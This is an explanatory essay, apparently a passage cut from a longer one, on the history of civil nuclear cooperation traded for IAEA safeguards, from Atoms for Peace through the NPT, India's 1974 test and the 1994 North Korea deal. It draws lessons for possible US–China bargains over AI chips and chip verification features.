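# Civil nuclear cooperation in exchange for safeguards, and what it suggests for AI chip bargains

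## What the nuclear bargain trades, and the chip bargain modelled on it

Civil nuclear cooperation is the supply of reactors, fuel, equipment and training by one state to another for peaceful use. Since the 1950s, suppliers have usually required the recipient to promise not to turn what it receives into weapons, and to let inspectors check. The inspectors mostly work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. Their accounting, inspection and surveillance are called safeguards. The agency also promotes atomic energy. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives its principal objective as "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity.

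Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, a state may hold nuclear material for energy, but it must declare how much it has and where (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). International inspectors then visit the declared facilities, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance.

Almost every country now takes part in some form. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of these states belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty has been in force since 1970, and its Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan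 have item-specific safeguards, which cover only listed facilities, material or equipment. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open selected facilities to safeguards under voluntary agreements.

Some writers on AI policy want a similar exchange for AI chips, in which a state would get access to chips or chip technology and accept verifiable limits in return. The hardest case is a bargain with a strategic rival, which in practice means an American offer to China. The nuclear comparison is already common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, including a "Chips for Peace" proposal named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Hatz also collects objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and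 hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable.

### Why nuclear technology is dual-use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear reactors and bombs both rely on fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor holds this reaction steady and turns its heat into electricity, while a bomb lets it multiply in about a millionth of a second. They differ mainly in how concentrated the material is and how it is arranged.

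Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Most power reactors need fuel of 3 to 5 percent, while bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, and making reactor fuel takes roughly two-thirds of the separation work that bomb material requires, because it removes most of the unwanted uranium. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, or just over one kilogram enriched to 90 percent.

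Bombs can also be made from plutonium. An ordinary power reactor produces it even if its operator doesn't want it, because some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A large reactor leaves more than 200 kilograms in its spent fuel each year. The plutonium is hard to use while it stays there, because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically, after which it can go into fresh fuel or a weapon. A country that has power reactors but neither enrichment nor reprocessing has no ready way to make bomb material, which is why these two processes cause so much more trouble in nuclear diplomacy than reactors do.

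A nuclear explosive requires only a small amount of material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors use these figures for planning. The figures include an allowance for material lost in manufacture, and a bomb could contain less.

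Inspection is feasible because atomic energy depends on a particular material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, started from this point. It argued that preventing misuse would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. But anyone who wanted explosives or power on a large scale needed uranium, which inspectors can look for and weigh.

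### AI chips, export controls and what a chip could reveal

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for training AI models or for running them, which is called inference. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Both tasks consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers, and an accelerator does many of these calculations at once. The best known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, calls these GPUs the hardware foundation of modern AI. Like a reactor, an accelerator can serve a civilian or a military customer, and the same chip can switch from a translation service to a weapons simulation within a day.

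One chip is of little strategic interest, however. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them, running without any loss, would need less than twelve days. The computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Running the models also takes large numbers of chips, since each user and each automated agent adds to the load. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and equates that to one to two leading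 AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Nuclear inspectors worry about kilograms of material, whereas chip inspectors would worry about tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and the buildings and power lines needed to run them.

US export controls limit who may buy such chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for shipping the most advanced ones to China and restricted the machines for making them. It normally refused applications. In January 2026, in a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it switched to case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets conditions on quantity, customer checks and testing. A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026, to stop what BIS (2026) describes as circumvention through data centres in third countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues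 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold works out at about 760 H200s.

A licence governs the sale of a chip but does not show what happens to it afterwards. Chip governance features are meant to fill that gap. They are functions on or around a chip that let an outsider verify or limit where, by whom or for what it is used. To check location, a trusted server can send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours this method, with physical inspections to follow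 up leads. To check ownership, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends searching corporate records for hidden owners before a sale, but concedes that such a search cannot monitor the buyer later. To check the size of a cluster, inspectors could use cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. Power draw and network traffic can reveal the type of workload. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Some designs would also limit use, such as a meter on the chip that could count operations and halt the chip when its licensed allowance runs out.

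These features differ greatly in how ready they are. Billing records exist today, but the tamper-resistant meter still has to be developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips in the field had it. The Chip Security Act, a bill under negotiation in Congress in November 2026, has a broad definition of "chip security mechanism" that includes software, hardware and even on-site audits, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

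### The chips outside American reach

Everything so far assumes that the chips come from a seller who can set terms. The United States can require governance features on Nvidia's products but not on Huawei's, and China buys more Huawei chips every year.

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises shipment figures from the market research company IDC. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000.

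| Supplier | Share of accelerators shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The shares of the five Chinese companies in the table add up to 47 percent, and IDC tracks six smaller Chinese companies as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang is a critic of the controls and so has an interest in that comparison, but the shift toward Chinese suppliers is not in doubt, because nine of the eleven increased their shipments.

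It is much less clear how much computing power these shares represent, because IDC counts units and one accelerator can be several times as powerful as another. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), points out that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether they include its most advanced chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also found Nvidia ahead in frontier training, the work that matters most to a bargain about frontier AI. American terms could therefore probably still apply to more of China's computing power than the 34 percent figure suggests, at least for training.

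There is little sign that selling China more American chips would reverse its move towards domestic ones. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that permission to sell the H200 helps Chinese companies train models in the short term but does not appear to change China's drive to build its own hardware. Beijing had already begun steering its companies towards domestic chips by the time President Trump allowed those sales, the Associated Press reports. Chinese companies even need approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington permits, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). The Chinese government may therefore only partly want what the United States would offer in a chip bargain.

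If every accelerator Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026 had carried a perfect set of governance features, those features would have covered one new accelerator in three. Smuggled chips would also have escaped control, unless the features worked without the owner's cooperation. To cover the rest, China would have to put features that Americans could trust on chips its own companies design and make, or let inspectors into the data centres that house them. Either step needs Beijing's consent, which an export licence cannot compel. Ansari argues that hardware features are practical because so few companies can make advanced chips, but that this concentration is fading and may last about as long as the most useful features take to develop.

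### Four questions for the nuclear record

Governments have offered civil nuclear cooperation in exchange for safeguards to allies, to poor countries that wanted electricity, to adversaries, and to India, which already had nuclear weapons when it made its deal with the United States in 2008. The terms varied widely, and four questions help distinguish the deals.

Nuclear bargains differ in whether the supplier offers a finished reactor, regular deliveries of fuel, or the knowledge of how to enrich uranium. In a chip bargain, the offer might be hardware, rented computing time in someone else's data centre, or the machines used in a chip factory.

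Some recipient states have accepted rules only for the equipment they imported. Others have placed all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, and a few have also given up enrichment or reprocessing, at least for a time.

How well compliance could be checked depended on who the inspectors were, what they could measure and how often they came. It depended at least as much on whether they had any way to find a facility that the state had never declared.

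Recipients have cheated on nuclear bargains, but suppliers have also changed their laws and stopped deliveries that recipients were counting on. A recipient can also outgrow the terms by learning to make what it used to import, which leaves the supplier with less to withhold.

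## 1953 to 1972: Atoms for Peace, Article IV and the first safeguards

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to draft proposals for eliminating atomic weapons. A panel of experts under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out the basis of the American position. The panel unanimously rejected a system close to today's, in which countries could produce enriched uranium and plutonium under inspection if they promised not to make bombs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, the panel believed that rivalry between nations would put more strain on inspectors than any technical skill could overcome. It wanted an international organisation to do all the dangerous work and supply countries with fuel for their reactors.

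The panel based its plan partly on the mistaken hope that "denaturing" reactor fuel would prevent anyone from using it in a weapon. Denaturing works for uranium but not for the plutonium from ordinary power reactors.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June 1946, added a demand that no country be able to veto action against a violator. The Soviet Union reacted with hostility, and the two governments could not agree on when the United States would give up its bombs, what inspectors could do, or who would enforce the rules. Even if they had agreed, the US Senate might have refused to ratify the treaty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. Later schemes had to work with governments that kept control of their own nuclear plants.

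### Eisenhower's offer

Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the UN General Assembly made a much more modest proposal. It asked the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, to hand over uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in regions short of power.

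Hatz describes Atoms for Peace as a grand bargain in which countries accepted oversight and limits on weapons in return for peaceful technology. That description fits the later programme better than it fits Eisenhower's speech. Eisenhower asked the Soviet Union to contribute uranium, and he said an advantage of his plan was that it could begin without the suspicions that any worldwide inspection system would cause. His offer to a rival therefore did not require that rival to accept inspectors.

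Eisenhower argued that the American lead could not last, because other countries would eventually learn to build bombs, and that even having far more bombs would not protect American cities. Joint contributions would begin to shrink the stockpiles. They would presumably also have weakened the United States less than the Soviet Union, since the American stockpile was much larger. The United States also wanted influence. Hatz notes that the programme reinforced American technological leadership and served to contain the Soviet Union. This makes sense because a country with an American reactor would need American fuel, training and spare parts for years. Eisenhower also hoped to show people everywhere that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments.

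The shared pool of material never became large enough to restrain either arsenal, but nuclear trade did grow. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which relaxed the severe legal restrictions on that trade. Section 123 of the act generally requires a cooperation agreement, now known as a 123 agreement, before significant American nuclear exports to a country. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists one with Canada that has been in force since July 1955. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that a 123 agreement sets the terms of trade but does not guarantee that any trade will happen, and that each export needs its own licence or other authorisation. The early agreements gave the United States the means to check that recipients kept its exports out of military use, but Congress did not require comprehensive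 safeguards until 1978.

Governments approved the Statute of the IAEA in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Besides promoting atomic energy, the agency was to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance did not further any military purpose. If the governments involved agreed, it could apply safeguards to anything it supplied, to trade between countries that requested them, and to any activity a government submitted. The Office of Technology Assessment judges the agency "necessarily far weaker" than the organisation the Americans had planned in 1946, since it neither owned nuclear plants nor had strong powers to inspect and punish.

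### Safeguards on listed items

The IAEA signed its first safeguards agreement, with Japan, in 1959 and carried out its first inspection in 1962. It also took over checks that supplier countries had made themselves, through safeguards transfer agreements in which a reactor's supplier and recipient asked the agency to inspect it. Governments that would not open a nuclear plant to American officials might open it to an agency they regarded as neutral.

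The rules expanded as the industry grew. The first set, from 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which is small for a power station. The Board of Governors, the committee of member states that runs the agency, extended them to larger reactors in 1964. A year later it approved new rules, INFCIRC/66 (information circular 66), for reactors of every size. The Board added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

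INFCIRC/66 is the basis for item-specific safeguards. The state promises not to use the listed items for any military purpose, and inspectors verify this but have no right to see anything else. India's reprocessing plant at Tarapur shows how narrow this can be. The plant ran without IAEA inspectors except when it was handling fuel that was itself under safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment records only three such periods between 1982 and 1985.

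INFCIRC/66 even lets a state take material out of safeguards, with the IAEA's consent, if it puts other material of suitable quantity and quality under them. Such a swap makes sense only in a country where some material is under safeguards and some is not. Such a country can run an inspected power reactor alongside an uninspected weapons programme without breaking its agreement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

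The NPT extended inspection from imported items to whole countries. It opened for signature on July 1, 1968 and took effect in March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it builds a bomb later. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

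The weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to acquire or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept comprehensive safeguards. It also bars members from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved comes under safeguards. Members could still sell to countries outside the treaty that accepted inspection of the purchase alone, and the main exporters agreed to end such sales only in 1992.

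Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes without discrimination", as long as they comply with Articles I and II. It also commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V goes further and promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excludes the cost of research. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

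People often summarise the treaty as technology in return for inspection, which is convincing as political history. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a similar bargain, in which states gain access to peaceful technology and give up the option of nuclear weapons, and it thinks many states would otherwise have refused to join. Legally, however, the two halves are much less equal than the word "bargain" suggests. A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept inspection under Article III even if nobody ever sells it a reactor. Article III also required the original members to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and bring them into force within another eighteen months. Article IV sets no deadline, quantity or price for the technology that suppliers are supposed to share.

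### The dispute over Article IV

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Governments have argued ever since about whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes them.

Those who think it does can point to the wording. Article IV lists no forbidden technologies, and Article III applies safeguards to material "whether it is being produced, processed or used", which suggests that its drafters expected non-nuclear-weapon states to produce some. Practice also supports this reading. West Germany ran a reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe from 1971 to 1991, and Japan has operated one at Tokai, both under IAEA safeguards. *International agreements as ...*, in the Iranian newspaper Iran Daily, complains that non-nuclear-weapon states have faced decades of suspicion when pursuing a right that the treaty explicitly recognises.

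The opposing argument starts from the condition that peaceful use must conform with Articles I and II. If a state can collect bomb material under a peaceful label and turn it into weapons before anyone can react, inspection no longer protects the other members. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) reports that State Department policy planners privately warned at the start, in 1968, that members without nuclear weapons could come within weeks of an arsenal by stockpiling bomb-usable fuel, and that their superiors filed the warning away.

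The IAEA's planning figures show why the planners were worried. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it already has the necessary factories and has built and tested the other components.

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
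| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

A state with only power reactors is in the lower half of the table. Reprocessing moves it to the upper half, where inspectors may have less than three weeks to notice a problem. The state could even follow the rules throughout, by building up plutonium under inspection, giving notice of withdrawal and making its bombs after leaving. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that plants handling such material in bulk should be forbidden unless there is highly credible assurance against diversion.

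This is a strong argument about what the rule should be, but a weaker reading of the current rule. The treaty prohibits making weapons but not stockpiling the material for them, a gap that the Office of Technology Assessment lists among the limits of safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state that enriches uranium for reactors, declares it and lets inspectors in has probably not broken the treaty. It may have if the peaceful purpose is a pretence, but the dispute would then be about evidence of its intentions.

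The treaty does not specify how much suppliers must share. Recipients can cite the "fullest possible exchange", and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that governments have sometimes come under pressure at the IAEA not to withhold help. Suppliers can answer that they decide what is possible, and that Article I forbids them to assist a weapons programme in any way. In practice, many have refused to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries they distrust. The wording gives them considerable room to refuse, because the first paragraph of Article IV says only that nothing in the treaty shall affect the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A country can use this to defend an enrichment plant it built itself, but cannot easily use it to demand that another country sell it centrifuges.

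### How comprehensive safeguards work

In April 1971 the Board of Governors approved INFCIRC/153, a model safeguards agreement for the new treaty, and the first agreements based on it followed in 1972. Safeguards begin with the state's declaration, which draws on a national system for tracking nuclear material. The full procedures start once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they exclude mines and ore mills. They also do not apply to material while a state uses it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as powering submarines, if the state has made an arrangement with the agency.

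The state then describes each facility's layout, the route material takes through it and the methods for measuring that material. Under the original rules, it could do this as late as 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The IAEA uses this design information to divide the plant into areas where it can measure what enters, what leaves and what is there, and to choose where to take the measurements. Inspectors also check that the building matches the design. This is laborious in a large reprocessing plant, where more than a thousand pipes and cables pass through the radiation shielding and any suitable pipe could carry plutonium out.

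The next step is accounting. The operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, and periodically measures everything on the site. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the IAEA's role to that of an auditor who independently checks a bank's books. Inspectors examine the records and compare them with the state's reports. They also count and weigh items and send samples to laboratories.

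Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. If an inspector has measured and sealed a container, an intact seal at the next visit shows that nobody has opened it. Cameras record the places where fuel or plutonium moves. These methods work best with solid objects and are much less useful once a reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel in acid.

A state can reject individual inspectors, and routine visits concentrate on the places it has declared. The model agreement allows special inspections elsewhere, but the IAEA almost never used this power before 1991. Baker finds that the system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities in those decades, though the weapons programmes behind them were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol to give inspectors wider access.

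If inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, which can find that the state has broken its agreement and report the breach to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot force its way into a building or impose penalties, but the Security Council can order a state to comply and authorise sanctions or military force.

### A worked example of material accounting

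The central figure in the accounts is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. It is the difference between what the books show and what the operator finds when it measures the stock. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships out 7,900 kg, and measures 580 kg at the end. By its records, the plant should have 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 = 600 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. That is two and a half times the significant quantity of 8 kg.

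The missing 20 kg may be only a measurement error. Plutonium in such a plant is spread through tanks and pipes in a corrosive, radioactive liquid, and no instrument measures it perfectly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium account. One percent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so an honest operator could easily report a MUF of 20 kg.

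This 80 kg is a standard deviation, so if nothing had been diverted, the plant's result would fall within 80 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time. Inspectors must choose how large a shortfall will trigger an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, the threshold is about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To give them a 95 percent chance of detecting it, a diversion must exceed that threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations, for a total of 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same calculation for a somewhat smaller throughput, with an error of 64 kg, and got 211 kg.

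The Office of Technology Assessment disputes the claim, sometimes made by critics of safeguards, that a state could take 80 kg from such a plant unnoticed. It points out that measurement errors go both ways. If the measurements happen to come out 80 kg too high, the theft goes unnoticed, but if they come out 80 kg too low, the plant appears to have lost 160 kg. The state cannot know in advance which will happen. With the threshold above, taking 80 kg would set off the alarm about a quarter of the time, which might well deter a cautious government.

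The objection is much weaker for a government that wants a single bomb. Taking 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than taking nothing. The 8 kg significant quantity may also be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces it to a provisional guideline that an advisory group proposed in 1977. The US Department of Energy has since stated that 4 kg of plutonium could hypothetically be enough for a bomb.

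The IAEA therefore depends on its other methods to detect small thefts. To obtain 8 kg of plutonium just after the fuel dissolves, a thief would have to remove about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive solution, which is hard to do in a building whose pipes inspectors have checked. Near the end of the process, 30 to 40 litres would be enough. More frequent measurement also helps, because less plutonium passes through the plant between measurements. One estimate put the remaining uncertainty at a large plant at 15 to 30 kg, still enough for several bombs.

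These figures are for the hardest case. In 1995 no reprocessing plant of this size was under full IAEA safeguards, although Japan was building one at Rokkasho. Accounting is far easier at an ordinary power station, where the plutonium stays inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. The MUF there should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or a theft. AI chips can also be counted one by one, so in this respect a chip inventory would be more like a power station's than a reprocessing plant's.

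### The five states that kept their freedom

The five recognised weapon states do not have to accept any of these procedures. Under a voluntary offer, each gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses where to apply safeguards.

| Type of safeguards | Who accepts them | What they cover | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | Mainly states outside the NPT | Listed facilities, material or equipment | Diversion or misuse of the listed items |
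| Comprehensive | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Diversion of declared material, and any undeclared material or activity |
| Voluntary offer | The five recognised weapon states | Facilities chosen by the IAEA from the state's list | Removal of material from safeguards, except as agreed |

These offers had a partly commercial purpose. Companies in countries such as West Germany and Japan would have to accept inspectors, and their governments worried that this would give American or British competitors an advantage. The offers helped to ease that worry, but they do not limit any state's arsenal. A weapon state can leave its military plants off the list and, under the terms of its agreement, withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA, short of money, inspects only a few of the facilities offered. In 1995 it had limited safeguards at the large French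 and British reprocessing plants and none at Russia's.

Enforcement has a similar gap. The five recognised weapon states are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto action against itself, which Baruch had tried to rule out in 1946.

This makes the NPT a poor precedent for limits on a great power. The United States and the Soviet Union designed a system in which other countries accepted inspection. China stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s, then joined as a weapon state, so it has never had to accept comprehensive safeguards. A chip bargain that required China to declare all its large data centres and open them to inspectors would put it in the position of Japan or Germany under the NPT. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that the treaty does not require China to accept comprehensive inspection.

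The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for inspecting a rival. Under the more ambitious ones, as Baker describes, each side declared the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the declaration with satellites and visits. Each government accepted inspectors because the other did too, not in exchange for technology. A chip agreement on those terms would have to cover American data centres as well as Chinese ones.

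## 1974 to 2018: stricter terms after India's test, and nuclear offers to North Korea, Iran and China

On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS (Canada-India-Reactor-United States), a research reactor near Mumbai. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor as foreign aid, and the United States provided the heavy water that slows its neutrons. *Exporting Disaster*, published by the campaign site DiaNuke, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million. Specialists knew well at the time that heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium and makes it an efficient producer of plutonium.

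India had promised both suppliers that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), no other country had exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use.

### Why India's assurances failed

The CIRUS agreement predated IAEA safeguards, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) points out, so Canada relied on India's promise without inspections. The governments also disagreed about what India had promised. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable from the day of the test, reviewed the record. In 1956 India had agreed to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and its use "for peaceful purposes". In 1970 Washington told India in writing that it would not consider a nuclear explosive made with CIRUS plutonium peaceful,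 whatever its purpose. India did not accept this interpretation. Schneider found no deception in the public statements of Indian officials, who had said only that they were studying peaceful explosions.

India's interpretation was less absurd in 1974 than it seems now. The United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours, and Article V of the NPT promised other countries the benefits of such explosions. But the same explosives could be used as weapons, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006) notes that India has since admitted it was testing a weapon design.

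The Americans therefore knew about the disagreement four years before the test but could do little about it. CIRUS had been running since 1960, and India could fuel it with its own uranium and had built its own plant to separate the plutonium. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after the test, which hurt India's power programme but did not recover any plutonium. CIRUS remained India's main source of plutonium for weapons until a larger reactor, Dhruva, took over in the 1980s.

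### Suppliers tighten the rules

In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and published their first guidelines in 1978. A buyer now had to accept safeguards on what it bought and promise explicitly not to use it in any nuclear explosive device, which ruled out India's interpretation. Suppliers were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are political commitments, so each government still decides on its own exports.

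Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Leventhal (2005) argues in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the law would not exist without CIRUS and the discovery that the United States had secretly supplied the reactor's heavy water. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the law made comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. It also provided for halting exports to a country that tested a nuclear device, violated its safeguards agreement or continued weapons work. Section 123 now also requires that the United States have the right to demand its equipment and material back after a test, and that the buyer get American approval before reprocessing American fuel.

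These conditions also applied to existing customers. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for 30 years to the power station it was building at Tarapur, in western India. India refused comprehensive safeguards, American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The United States blamed India's test for the cutoff, while Indian officials blamed the United States for changing its laws halfway through a contract. The Indian grievance lasted for decades.

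Most other suppliers kept selling to countries with item-specific safeguards until the early 1990s. Discoveries in Iraq then discredited the existing system. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had comprehensive safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, teams with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets and working on a bomb design. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings that the IAEA inspectors had never entered.

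In 1992 the NSG made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply to non-nuclear-weapon states, though it exempted India from this rule in 2008. It also began to control dual-use industrial equipment of the kind Iraq had bought. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can swab surfaces for microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

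Adopting the protocol is voluntary, but suppliers can make it a condition of trade. A US law of December 2019 generally bars the president from sending Congress the proliferation assessment needed for a new 123 agreement unless the other government implements the protocol. The president can still send the assessment 90 days after explaining to Congress why the agreement would serve national security.

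### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times, and so might be hiding more of it. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it was due to take effect.

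The crisis resumed in spring 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the Clinton administration considered an air strike. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and obtained the outline of a deal, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October.

The United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, the ordinary kind of power reactor, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. South Korea agreed to pay about 70 percent of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, and Japan most of the rest.

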